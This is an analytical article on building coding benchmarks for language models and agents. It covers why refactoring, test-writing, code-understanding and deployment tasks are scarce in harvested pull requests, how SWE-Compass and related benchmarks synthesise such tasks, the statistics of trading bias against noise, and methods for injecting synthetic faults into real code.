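# Mixing real and synthetic tasks in coding benchmarks

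## Why some kinds of coding task are scarce in benchmarks

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. Researchers and AI companies use it to compare how many tasks different language models and agents solve. Most well-known benchmarks take their tasks from public software projects, which keep open records of the problems developers met and the code that resolved them. These records contain many bug fixes in a form that a benchmark can use, but very few usable examples of some other kinds of work, such as explaining how code works or repairing a broken installation.

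Some benchmark builders fill such gaps with synthetic tasks, in which a program or a language model made the request, the fault or the reference solution. In a real task, the request and the reference solution both come from developers' work. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) mixed the two in *SWE-Compass*, a benchmark of 2,000 tasks across eight categories of work. It is a useful running example because they report how short of material they were and what they believe synthesis can preserve.

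### What a repository-level task consists of

Suppose a date library crashes on 29 February. A user reports the crash in an issue, which is a ticket on the project's public page. A developer changes six lines of the library, adds a test that feeds it 29 February, and submits both as a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. Once they merge it, a benchmark builder can use it to make a task with four parts. The repository snapshot is the whole codebase just before the change. The issue text is the request. The six changed lines are the reference patch, which the solver never sees. The new test is the oracle, which is used to check whether an answer is right.

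*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) set this format, and most later benchmarks keep to it. An answer is graded by applying the solver's patch to the snapshot and running the tests. The test for 29 February, which failed on the old code, must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. The tasks in *SWE-bench* are much larger than the example. The average snapshot has about 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, and the average reference patch changes 33 lines. The median task also has 51 tests that check whether the patch broke anything else.

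Collecting tasks from real pull requests means discarding most of them. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed a test file, which left 11,407. Then they installed each project and ran the tests twice, first with only the developer's new tests added and then with the fix as well. They kept a candidate if everything installed and ran, and if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated much the same steps, narrowing roughly 450,000 pull requests to 153,400 candidates and then to 21,336 tasks.

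### Why the filters favour bug fixes

Each of those filters is reasonable, and together they nearly define a bug fix. Someone reported a problem, someone else fixed it, and a test fails on the code before the fix and passes after it. Other kinds of work fail at least one of the filters.

New features are the mildest case, because they are scarce largely through builders' filtering, and a builder who wants them can get many of them back without inventing anything. If the date library gains a function for counting working days, the developer's test calls that function, which doesn't exist in the old snapshot, so the test cannot run. Jimenez and colleagues dropped such tasks because a solver can't know what name the developer chose. *SWE-Factory* (2025) also objects to them, because they can make a model look worse than it is. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) instead treated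 the failed build as a sign that the pull request adds a feature. In a sample of 488 of their tasks that they labelled by hand, 38.5% of the linked issues were feature requests, against about 9% by their count in SWE-bench. They add the missing function signatures to the request as hints, so that the solver doesn't have to guess the names.

Refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and performance tasks are scarce for a different reason. The program is meant to give the same results before and after the change, so every test passes both times. Suitable pull requests exist, but the standard check discards them because no test goes from failing to passing. A builder can recover some with another rule. Xu and colleagues looked for pull requests that passed all tests before and after but ran more than 30% faster afterwards. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*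 (2025), a survey of the field, describes a separate benchmark, SWE-Perf, based on 140 performance pull requests.

For three further categories no change of filter is enough, because the pull request contains no ready-made oracle at all.

- **Code understanding.** The answer is an explanation in words. No test can run it, and developers rarely leave behind a question with an agreed answer.
- **Test writing.** The developer's tests were the oracle in the bug-fixing task. Here they are one possible answer, and something else has to judge whether a different set of tests is any good.
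- **Configuration and deployment.** The answer is an environment in which the software installs and runs. A harvesting pipeline builds that environment itself before the task begins, and drops the pull requests for which it can't.

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) is a survey with a table of benchmarks that runs to May 2026. The table lists most of them under bug fixes, features or both, and only a few under refactoring or maintenance.

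### How narrow the existing collections are

Xu and colleagues tried to measure the gap between what developers ask for and what benchmarks contain. They first had a language model label coding discussions from GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and revised the labels over five rounds to arrive at eight categories: implementing features, enhancing features, fixing bugs, refactoring, optimising performance, understanding code, writing tests, and configuration and deployment. They then labelled 2,480 tasks from five public benchmarks: 500 from SWE-bench Verified, 500 from SWE-bench-Live, 300 from SWE-bench Multilingual, 731 from SWE-bench Pro and 449 from SWE-rebench. They report that all of the tasks were bug fixes and that 71.7% were in Python.

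The 100% is hard to believe, and their own paper contains a reason to doubt it: a table comparing SWE-Compass with earlier benchmarks credits SWE-bench Pro with four task types. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, who built that benchmark, say that it includes feature requests as well as bug fixes, and they spell out the expected class and function names for the tasks that need them. An independent count points the same way. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, ran an automatic labelling system over three of the same five benchmarks:

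| Benchmark | Tasks labelled | Bug fixes, per Zhao and colleagues | Bug fixes, per Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 87.0% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 47.3% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 89.3% | 100% |

If the lower figures are right, about 480 of these 1,531 tasks are not bug fixes. That would be nearly a fifth of the whole sample of 2,480, even if the other two benchmarks contain only bug fixes. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since Zhao and colleagues sort tasks into 26 families, and a finer scheme will classify some borderline repairs as something else. But this difference in definitions is unlikely to explain a drop from 100% to 47%.

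The Python figure needs a smaller correction. Three of the five benchmarks contain only Python, and they supply 1,449 of the 2,480 tasks, so more than half of the sample was certain to be Python. The imbalance is real, but its size depends on the choice of benchmarks.

Bug fixes dominate the older collections of coding tasks, though there are some feature tasks too. Categories without a ready-made oracle are nearly absent from automatically harvested benchmarks, but experts can write such tasks by hand. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines the nine coding benchmarks that appear in the reports for three frontier models of October 2026. One of the nine, SWE-Atlas, has 124 tasks that ask questions about a codebase, 90 in test writing and 70 in refactoring. Experts wrote all 284, and three other experts reviewed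 each one. Writing tasks with that much care works, but it does not produce thousands of them.

### How few pull requests become usable tasks

A missing oracle is one cause of scarcity. The other, for Xu and colleagues, was the labour of getting old code to run. They began with active, popular repositories and filtered the pull requests down to about 50,000 good ones. For each they generated a container, a sealed copy of the operating system, libraries and tools that the project needs. Only about 2% of these, or 1,000, built and ran properly at the first attempt. Thirty expert annotators then read the error logs and repaired what they could, which raised the total to about 4,000, or 8%. These environments were spread over eight categories, ten programming languages and eight application areas, so the rare combinations will have had almost none.

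This bottleneck has since eased considerably. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the share of environments that build rose from 16.5% to 57.2%, yielding more than 100,000 environments in twelve languages. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered 33.3 million pull requests to about a million and turned 75.9% of those into working tasks. A further batch of pull requests with no linked issue brought the total to 807,693. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 8% in SWE-Compass, because each team began with a differently filtered pool and set its own standard for success. Still, collecting 4,000 environments today would not require thirty people to read error logs.

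More environments do not bring more kinds of task, however. Chen and colleagues' agent can write a new test when the developer's own tests are awkward to run, but they discard any pull request without recognisable tests, and they describe the resulting tasks as mainly about resolving issues. Adding more bug fixes does not make up for a shortage of code-understanding tasks. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), which turns past bug fixes into new tasks, also lists the pace of software development, the availability of repositories and the cost of writing and checking tasks as limits on the supply of real tasks.

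### What it means to preserve the character of real tasks

To address the shortage, Xu and colleagues took five of the categories in *SWE-Compass* from real pull requests and synthesised the three without a ready-made oracle, by having a model write requests or by removing something from working material. They describe this as "carefully controlled synthesis while maintaining consistency with real-world task characteristics". The abstracts of the original paper and the ICML 2026 version both say that all 2,000 tasks come from authentic pull requests. This is a fair description of the starting material, but it is not true of the questions that a model wrote.

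They do not say which characteristics they have in mind, and the phrase can carry at least three meanings.

Realism can mean that synthetic tasks look like real ones, with requests of similar length and tone, patches of similar size, and the same sorts of files. Claims of realism often rest on this resemblance. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that its task descriptions average 1,417 characters, against 1,427 in a collection of real user requests, and cites the match as support for the benchmark's realism. But resemblance depends on what one measures. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares benchmarks that all carry the label "feature" and finds that their code changes differ in kind. In one of them, FeatureBench, the solver has to restore deleted code, so the reference patches consist almost entirely of added lines. That pattern results from how the tasks were made and is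 little indication of how much a solver has to invent.

The phrase can also mean that synthetic tasks are *as hard* as real ones, so that solvers have the same average success rate on both. Or it can mean that solvers *rank in the same order* on both, so that a solver that beats another on the real tasks also beats it on the synthetic ones.

In an invented example, a benchmark builder has a small set of real test-writing tasks and three batches of synthetic ones, and runs two solvers, A and B, on all of them.

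| Batch | Looks like the real tasks? | Solver A | Solver B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks | – | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Deleted tests | Yes | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Logic puzzles | No | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Tiny functions | No | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Each batch passes one of the three checks and fails the other two. For the deleted-test batch, the builder removed tests from real projects and asked the solvers to write them again. These tasks looked the same as real ones, but the files still contain similar tests, which B is very good at adapting, so the batch is too easy and ranks B above A. The logic puzzles involve no repository. They happen to have the right average difficulty, but they also rank B first because B is better at puzzles. The tiny functions look nothing like real work and are far too easy, yet A still leads B by the same 20 points.

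If two kinds of task are "equally hard" in the sense that each solver scores the same on both, then both kinds must also rank those solvers in the same order. This is a much stronger condition than equal average scores, and it holds only for the solvers that the builder ran. A later solver with different habits could score higher on one kind than on the other.

Researchers who study measurement have long distinguished between kinds of validity. Berndt and colleagues separate face validity (a measure plausibly represents what it is supposed to measure) from convergent validity (several measures of the same thing relate to one another as they should), and they note that a measure needs several forms of evidence. Resemblance is mostly evidence of face validity, and agreement on rankings is mostly evidence of convergent validity.

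The three claims also differ in what a builder needs to check them. Checking resemblance requires only real requests, which are easy to find for code understanding because developers ask one another such questions in public every day. Comparing difficulty or rankings requires real tasks of the same category that have a working oracle, and the builder resorted to synthetic tasks because such real tasks were lacking.

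## Deciding whether to fill a gap with synthetic tasks

Whether a shortage of test-writing or deployment tasks matters depends on the score's target distribution, which is the mix of real work the score is meant to represent. Suppose a company is choosing an agent for its own developers, who want code explained in 18% of their requests and help with deployment in 1%. Leaving deployment tasks out of the benchmark can make the score for the whole mix wrong by at most one point, while leaving out code-explanation tasks can make it wrong by up to 18.

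### Where the category shares come from

Xu and colleagues derived the eight categories in SWE-Compass from forum posts. Such posts are public and plentiful, but people tend to post the problems they couldn't solve alone, so routine work is underrepresented. Xu and colleagues also used the posts only to decide which categories to include, then sampled tasks to balance them, so the mix in SWE-Compass is not an estimate of how often developers do each kind of work.

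Conversations with coding assistants are closer to what an agent will face. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, had a language model sort about 14,000 messages that developers typed into JetBrains programming tools. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%. The same classifier labeled 39.1% of SWE-Bench Pro as bug fixes and 54.7% as new features, which together cover nearly the whole benchmark. Many of the developers' messages asked for explanation, planning, review, refactoring or running commands. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected more than 229,000 requests to coding agents from public repositories. The most common specific request was to understand existing code (18.2%), followed by debugging and writing new code (12.1% each), though 31.5% of requests were classified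 as "other".

These percentages are rough, so a difference of a few points between two sources means little. Three classifier models agreed on only 76.1% of the JetBrains labels, and Slinko and colleagues had no human-labelled set to check the labels against. Slinko and colleagues put the share of bug fixes in SWE-Bench Pro at 39%, Zhao and colleagues at 47%, and Xu and colleagues at 100%.

Each log also covers only the users of particular products. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, a larger share than for the other agents it studied. Slinko and colleagues compared their sessions with three public collections, including SWE-chat, and found that all four differed. They conclude that no mix is realistic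 for everyone, and that builders should name a use case and measure it. This seems right, and it means the claim that synthetic tasks keep "real-world task characteristics" is incomplete unless the builder says whose work is meant.

Telemetry, the usage data that a tool records automatically, provides far more data but covers a narrower range of developers' work. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) started from over a billion code completions, in which an editor suggests the next lines and the developer accepts, edits or rejects them. They drew 50,000, favouring suggestions that developers had rejected or heavily edited, and labelled 3,000 of these by hand. They kept a category if it accounted for at least 5% of the poorly received completions in four or more of six languages. The six resulting categories, such as calling a library function correctly or continuing a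 pattern, show where developers often rejected or heavily edited the tool's suggestions. They don't show how developers spend their day, and completion logs contain no planning or code review. The benchmark has 50 tasks for every pairing of language and category, although Python and JavaScript made up about 55% of the completions. Kumarappan and colleagues describe it as a balanced diagnostic set, not a proportional sample.

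Even a benchmark built directly from production use can lose the original mix of tasks. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built at Meta from requests that developers had typed to a coding assistant, each paired with the code change that followed. Refactoring and feature requests are the largest categories, and no category exceeds a quarter of the tasks. But the filters cut tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. They removed documentation, code explanation, UI-only changes, test generation and multi-turn conversations, so the benchmark reflects the mix of work that tests can grade. A builder who wants the target distribution should count the requests in each category before filtering them.

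*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* found that tasks with the same label can involve quite different changes, so matching the share of each task type is not enough either. Conversely, *RealSWE* matches SWE-chat in the kinds of information its requests contain, but its 381 tasks are 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests, which is very different from the mix in SWE-chat.

### Leaving a category out, or reporting it with wide error bars

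Once the target is clear, the simplest way to deal with a category that has few real tasks is to omit it and say so. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) lists infrastructure, networking and security among the areas it leaves out. Omitting a category adds no error to the others, and it makes sense when the missing work is a small part of the target or when nobody has a trustworthy way to grade it. But people quote the headline score without the list of omissions.

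If only a few real tasks exist, the builder can report the score on them with its uncertainty. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the solver's pass rate on such tasks and n is the number of tasks. At a pass rate of 40%, ten tasks give a standard error of 15.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±30 points. With 100 tasks, the interval is still nearly ±10 points. Reporting the score this way is honest, but ten tasks will rarely be enough to show which of two solvers is better.

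Published intervals can also be too narrow. Raghavendra and colleagues report 43.5% ± 3.3 points for their best system on 284 tasks, which treats three attempts at each task as 852 independent results. Repeated attempts reduce the noise from a solver's inconsistency, but they add no new tasks. If all three attempts at a task always ended the same way, the interval would be ± 5.8 points. The right interval for generalising to similar tasks lies between these two. For their 70 refactoring tasks alone, the same calculation gives between about ± 7 and ± 12 points.

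### Harvesting more real tasks or commissioning them

Collecting real tasks automatically is now easy enough that a benchmark builder should try it before writing synthetic ones. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that starts from a written specification of the tasks a researcher wants. A language model turns the specification into search rules and a construction plan. Agents then search GitHub for suitable material and build tasks from it, and the system reruns each task's scripts in a fresh container. The rerun is needed, since 108 of the 198 finished tasks had failed it at least once, often because a build relied on something the agent had left behind.

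Bouzenia and Pradel asked for 50 tasks of each of four kinds: repairing programs, writing tests that reproduce a reported issue, tuning compiler settings, and fixing warnings from a code-checking tool. Of the 198 tasks delivered, 180 met all seven of their criteria, such as having a real source and producing the expected result. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, delivered 200 tasks from the same specifications, and 10 met all seven criteria. On average, each task cost $0.79 and took 36 minutes. When a stronger model built the tasks, the averages were about $10 and 9 minutes.

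Issue reproduction was the weakest of the four kinds, with 39 good tasks out of 50. It is also the kind closest to test writing, which is a scarce category. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 tasks by hand and rejected three, all from this group. In two of the three, the agent had replaced the original issue text with its own problem description, so a collection of real tasks ended up containing synthetic requests. Six of the 40 also had a faulty overall check. One kind of fault let a patch pass if it marked the test as skipped. A benchmark builder therefore still has to read a sample of the tasks.

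Harvesting works here because each of the four kinds has a check that a computer can run. For code understanding there is usually no such check to find, and somebody has to write one. That is what the experts behind SWE Atlas did for its codebase questions, test-writing tasks and refactorings:

- For a question, they wrote a checklist of about ten points on average, and an answer has to satisfy every one.
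- For test writing, the grader runs the solver's tests on the working code and again after replacing the relevant code with an empty stub. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second. A checklist then covers whether they test everything the request asked for.
- For refactoring, the existing tests must still pass, and a checklist covers matters such as whether the solver removed the old code.

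On refactoring, the models' pass rates were roughly 15 to 40 points lower on the checklist than on the tests, so grading by tests alone would have made the category look much easier.

Expert-written tasks fall between "real" and "synthetic". A person wrote the request, but nobody needed the work done, and this can affect how the request is written. The sample codebase question in Raghavendra and colleagues' paper has more than 150 words, while the first message of a session in the JetBrains data averages 31. Experts may write more thorough questions than developers usually ask. Commissioning this much expert work is also slow.

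### What synthesis offers

Privacy may be the strongest reason to use synthetic tasks. Kumarappan and colleagues had many real completions but could not publish their users' code, so they had three language models write new examples of the situations they had found in the telemetry. All 1,800 tasks in the resulting benchmark, DevBench, are synthetic, but their categories come from real use. Outsiders can inspect the tasks but have to take their realism partly on trust. Jha and colleagues at Meta instead kept the developers' exact words and the company's code, which makes their benchmark more clearly realistic but prevents them from releasing it. A company that holds private originals can also run the same solvers on the originals and the synthetic versions, and publish only the two sets of scores.

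Synthesis is also quick, though human review slows it down. The three generators produced 2,052 candidates in 6 to 12 hours. Automatic checks removed 89 that did not run properly and 41 that closely resembled tasks in public benchmarks, and human reviewers rejected another 122. The most common reason, given in 32% of rejections, was oversimplified or "textbook-perfect" code. Another 28% of rejections were for tasks that were not complex enough compared with the telemetry. Two reviewers read each task, so synthesis still required thousands of human judgements.

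Contamination, the risk that a solver saw the answer during training, is seldom a sufficient reason on its own to write synthetic tasks. Newly written tasks are less exposed to it, but they can repeat familiar patterns, and their advantage fades once the benchmark is public. Contamination of real tasks can also be limited or checked. Jha and colleagues use private code and replace old tasks regularly, and Bouzenia and Pradel take their issue-reproduction tasks mostly from pull requests merged in 2026. SWE Atlas includes refactoring and test-writing tasks whose solutions are in public repositories, but a comparison of correct submissions with the originals found no clear sign of memorisation.

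Synthesis also lets a builder choose the mix of tasks. Slinko and colleagues kept the real tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, split their requests into several turns, and added model-written questions about the code. Each question came with a hidden reference answer and a script that checked that answer against the repository. They compared the result with the JetBrains sessions on three distributions: the length of conversations, the kinds of request, and which kind follows which. For each distribution they computed a similarity S, equal to 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so S is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The alignment score is 100 × (S₁ × S₂ × S₃)^(1/3). Adding the questions raised it from 59.6 to 77.8.

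That is an improvement in the mix, but the score measures only lengths, labels and their order, so a benchmark could reach 100 with questions that no developer would ask. DevBench's statistical check has a similar limit, because it compares synthetic tasks only with other synthetic tasks. Solvers ranked in nearly the same order whichever of the three generators had written the tasks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91, which makes it less likely that a generator's tasks favour related models.

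### How much bias is worth accepting

A benchmark score based on only a few real tasks is noisy. Using many synthetic tasks instead reduces the noise but may bias the score.

Let p be the solver's true pass rate on the category, across all the work in the target distribution. If the builder has n real tasks drawn at random from that work, the score on them is right on average. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth, is just its variance:

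p(1 − p)/n

Now suppose the builder has N synthetic tasks, on which the solver's true pass rate is p + b. The difference b is the bias. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is approximately:

b² + p(1 − p)/N

The approximation is to use p in place of p + b in the variance, and it hardly matters for the numbers below. The synthetic tasks give the smaller error when b² + p(1 − p)/N is less than p(1 − p)/n. Rearranging gives the condition:

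|b| < √( p(1 − p) × (1/n − 1/N) )

With a pass rate of 40% and 200 synthetic tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.24 and 1/N is 0.005. For ten real tasks, the limit is √(0.24 × (0.1 − 0.005)), or about 0.15.

| Real tasks available | Standard error using only real tasks | Largest bias at which 200 synthetic tasks do better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 15.1 points |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |

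Making more synthetic tasks raises the limit only slightly. The limit never exceeds √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error in the middle column, however large N becomes. With ten real tasks, a million synthetic ones would raise the limit from 15.1 points to 15.5.

Correlation between synthetic tasks does more harm. A model tends to pass or fail tasks made from the same few files together. If 200 of them carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the bias limit with ten real tasks drops to 11 points. A set of 50 real tasks is then better than the synthetic set, even if the synthetic set has no bias.

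The formula favors the real tasks by assuming that they are a random sample of the target. Harvested tasks have been filtered, and Jha and colleagues say that theirs are probably cleaner and better specified than ordinary requests. If the real tasks are biased, the square of that bias must be added to their side of the comparison, and the synthetic tasks can be somewhat further from the target and still do better.

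In another respect, the formula favors synthetic tasks too much. It treats a point of bias and a point of random error as equally bad, but a reader can see only the random error. Ten real tasks give an interval of about 30 points either way, and nobody will rely on them for a close decision. Two hundred synthetic tasks with a bias of 15 points have almost the same mean squared error, but their interval is about 7 points either way and will usually miss the true value. The formula also covers only one solver's score. When a builder compares solvers, a bias that is the same for all of them cancels out, but one that differs between them can change their order.

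Synthetic tasks can therefore help most where real tasks are fewest, but their bias is also hardest to measure there. A builder estimates the bias by subtracting the score on the real tasks from the score on the synthetic ones, so noise from a small real sample carries over into the estimate. With ten real tasks and 200 synthetic ones, the standard error of the estimate is about 16 points, which is more than the 15 points of bias the builder could accept. With no real tasks, the builder can't estimate the bias this way at all. A bias of about 15 points is quite possible. On SWE Atlas's refactoring tasks, the choice between tests and a checklist moved pass rates by at least that much.

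This is a good reason to spend on real tasks first, wherever a computer can check the answers. At Bouzenia and Pradel's prices, going from 10 real tasks to 50 would cost about $30 to $400 in model fees, and the tasks would also take time to inspect. The standard error would fall by more than half, and synthetic tasks would then have to give a score within 6 points of the true one to do better. For code understanding, where automatic checks are scarce, a few dozen expert-written questions will cost more and still leave a noisy score, but a builder who then synthesises hundreds of questions can at least compare them with the expert-written ones.

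## Building synthetic tasks from real code

Nearly all methods for making synthetic tasks start from a real repository that installs and runs. They differ in how much of the developers' work they keep. In some, the developers' change and tests stay as they were and only the request is new. In others, a model writes both the fault and the bug report, and only the code around them is real. Researchers developed many of these methods to produce training tasks, where a few odd ones among tens of thousands do little harm. Odd tasks matter more in a benchmark because each one counts towards the score.

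### Asking for work that developers have already done

To create test-writing tasks, Xu and colleagues picked real pull requests in which developers had added more than five test functions. They gave GPT-5 the code change and the developers' tests and asked it to write a request, such as one for unit tests to verify the patch. They kept the cases where the test suite was incomplete, and the solver has to complete it.

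The code, the change and the original tests are all real. The request is generic, though, whereas a developer would probably name the behaviour that worried them. Requiring at least six new tests also leaves out small fixes that need only one or two. Xu and colleagues grade the results by line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. A test that calls a function without checking the result can still reach full coverage.

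In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter oracle. A solver's tests must pass on the developers' fix and fail on every "bad patch", a plausible but wrong attempt at the fix. The researchers tried to collect three bad patches for each issue by running a repair agent with fairly weak models and keeping its failures. For Python, they also had a model damage the correct fix. The bad patches are small. Those for C++ add about 5 lines on average, while the developers' fixes add 181. Bad patches probably resemble a hasty first attempt more than a careful fix that misses one case.

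Most of OmniCode's 1,794 tasks come from 494 real pull requests in 28 projects. Each pull request has an issue, a fix and tests. The pull requests serve directly as 494 issue-fixing tasks, and Sonwane and colleagues derived another 885 tasks in test writing and code review from them. For the remaining 415 tasks, on coding style, the team ran linters, programs that flag breaches of coding conventions, over the same 28 repositories. They discarded trivial violations such as missing newlines and grouped the rest by file, at about nine per task. A solver's score is the number of violations it fixes minus the number it introduces, divided by the original number, with a minimum of zero. If any test breaks, the score is zero.

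The style tasks use real violations in unaltered code. But the projects' developers had left those violations in place, so some of these tasks may be work that nobody wanted done.

Without the style tasks, OmniCode has 1,379 tasks from 494 pull requests, nearly three per pull request. Tasks from the same pull request aren't independent, so the set provides less information than 1,379 independent tasks would. The same is true of tasks made from the same few files.

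*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reuses old pull requests in another way. It installs the current version of a project once, gives a model the changes from an old pull request, and asks it to undo them in the current code. If an existing test then fails, as happened in about a third of attempts, the solver must repair the code. Because all of a project's tasks share one installation, nobody has to rebuild old versions, which was the slow part of making SWE-Compass.

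Undoing an old change to a project creates a fairly realistic fault, because the project once had that bug or lacked that feature. But code written since then may depend on the old fix, so undoing it today can break things that worked when the bug was first reported.

### Breaking a working installation

For configuration and deployment, Xu and colleagues started from a working Dockerfile, the file that lists the system, tools and packages a container needs. They removed or replaced packages at random, rebuilt the container, and kept a case only if the change reproducibly broke the build or made the software misbehave. The solver has to repair the broken environment, and a repair is known to exist because the original Dockerfile worked.

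Removing or replacing packages reproduces only some of the ways real installations fail. When Xu and colleagues' annotators repaired failed builds earlier in the project, they found missing dependencies, version conflicts and mismatched operating systems. Removing a package imitates a missing dependency well, and replacing one may create a version conflict, but neither produces an operating-system mismatch. The annotators' roughly 3,000 repairs might have made more realistic tasks, because nobody had planned the failures and a person had found each solution. Those tasks would still have been imperfect, since a script had written the Dockerfiles.

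The random deletions may also be easier to repair than they look. Xu and colleagues had filled in the Dockerfiles from the projects' own configuration files, such as lists of required packages. A solver can identify a missing package by reading the same list.

### Model-written questions and reviews

Code-understanding tasks ask about a real pull request, but a model writes both the questions and the grading criteria. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the issue, the code change and the tests, and had it write several questions, such as which functionality the change affects. A scoring function removed trivial or ambiguous questions. For each remaining question, GPT-5 wrote a checklist of points about the purpose of the change, its dependencies and its likely effects. A judging model scored each answer by the share of points it satisfied, and gave zero to answers that contained only code.

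This partial credit makes the scores hard to compare with those of SWE Atlas, where an answer has to satisfy every point. The questions also all concern finished changes. The method cannot easily produce the questions developers often ask before changing code, such as where a value comes from, or questions about old code that no recent pull request touches. If GPT-5 misunderstands a change, the same mistake can enter both the question and the checklist. Experts checked every sampled task in SWE-Compass, but they could easily have missed such a mistake because the checklist would still agree with the question.

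OmniCode's code-review tasks have a related weakness. A model is given the issue, a bad patch and the developers' correct fix, and writes a review that explains how to improve the bad patch. The solver receives the issue, the bad patch and the review. Sonwane and colleagues read a subset of the reviews and found that they were informative but did not give away the whole solution. Human reviewers do not usually have the finished fix. They ask questions, suggest things that turn out to be wrong and object to matters of taste. A reviewer that has already seen the fix will do this much less.

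### Putting a fault into working code

Synthetic bugs can be useful even though bug fixing has more real tasks than any other category. A project or programming language may have few usable issues, and synthesis lets the builder choose each bug's location and type.

The simplest method is rule-based mutation, where a program changes code by fixed rules. As *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes it, the program finds a suitable piece of code, checks that the planned edit makes sense there, and makes one exact change. Before it alters a loop, for example, it checks that the function contains one. A typical mutation swaps an operator, so that "less than" becomes "less than or equal to". The result is always valid code and takes almost no effort to make. But it is a small slip in one place, while many real bugs involve a misunderstanding that affects several places.

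Yang and colleagues tried two ways of using a language model to make changes that are less mechanical. In a model edit, the model sees a function and has to introduce a bug. In a model rewrite, it sees only the function's header and description and has to write a new body, so any bugs are unintentional. Yang and colleagues also combined several bugs from the same file or module to make tasks that need more than one repair.

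They ran the project's tests on every candidate and kept those that made a passing test fail. They report the cost per candidate, and dividing it by the share that broke a test gives the cost of a usable fault:

| Method | Candidates that broke a test | Median lines edited | Cost per usable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based mutation | 40.2% | 5 | almost nothing |
| Model edit | 56.0% | 3 | 0.7 cents |
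| Model rewrite | 35.0% | 24 | 11 cents |
| Undone pull request | 33.8% | 14 | 16 cents |
| Combined faults | 96.9% | 11 | almost nothing beyond its parts |

Writing the issue text adds about 2.5 cents per fault. The collection of 50,137 faults from 128 Python projects cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours, but that price includes issue texts for only 10,000 of the faults.

The 24 lines for rewrites overstate the size of the bug, because when a model writes a function from scratch, most lines differ from the original, including many that work correctly. *SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach and found that restoring the original function was sometimes an unnatural fix, since a person repairing one mistake would not replace everything around it. It instead took fixes from a repair agent's successful attempts. That works for training data, but the agent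 had solved only 1,661 of the 9,459 faults, so a benchmark limited to those would contain only the easiest 18%. A benchmark graded by tests can keep the original function as proof that the task is solvable, but should not use its length as a measure of difficulty.

Pham and colleagues also considered which functions to rewrite. A random choice often lands on code that hardly matters, so for part of their collection they favoured functions that many tests use. If d(c) is the number of tests that run component c, they selected it with probability

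P(c) = d(c) / (sum of d over all components)

A function run by 30 tests is therefore ten times as likely to be chosen as one run by three. This steers the faults towards central code. In a small study, programmers found these faults hard to tell from real bugs.

It also strengthens a bias that all these methods share toward bugs that existing tests catch. In a typical SWE-bench task, the project's existing tests had missed the bug, and the developer wrote a new test along with the fix. A synthetic fault has to break an existing test, so in a real project the developers would probably have caught it before anyone outside saw it. A solver can also find it by running the test suite, unless the builder removes the failing test from the snapshot. The filter excludes bugs that existing tests miss, which are the ones users report. *SWE-at-Scale* acknowledges this as a limitation, especially for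 projects with weak tests.

### Faults from feature work, other projects and past fixes

Developers usually introduce bugs by accident while trying to do something else. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this in *BugPilot*. They told an agent to invent a new feature for a project and add it without breaking anything, making at least two related changes in different files. If a test failed afterwards, the modified project became a bug-fixing task. If none failed, they had the agent keep changing the code until one did, so the bugs were not always entirely accidental.

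The resulting changes affect an average of 4.2 files and add a net 416 lines, though the actual mistake may be a single line. The averages for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, are 1.2 files and about 6 lines. About half of the added material is documentation, and about half of the files are new.

Some synthetic tasks contain no mistake to fix. One example in *BugPilot* comes from Faker, a library that generates fake data from "providers" such as addresses and names. The issue text reports an unexpected technology entry, apparently the new feature, in the list of providers. The test fails because it compares the list with a fixed one. In another example, from the code-highlighting library Pygments, a test fails with a congratulatory message because the colour contrast has improved. In both cases a developer would normally update the test. A pass-to-fail check cannot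 distinguish a regression from an intended change, so a solver may have to delete a good feature to pass.

Such faults also arise only when the agent makes mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues note that feature addition may become less useful once a strong model stops breaking things. The same should hold for model rewrites.

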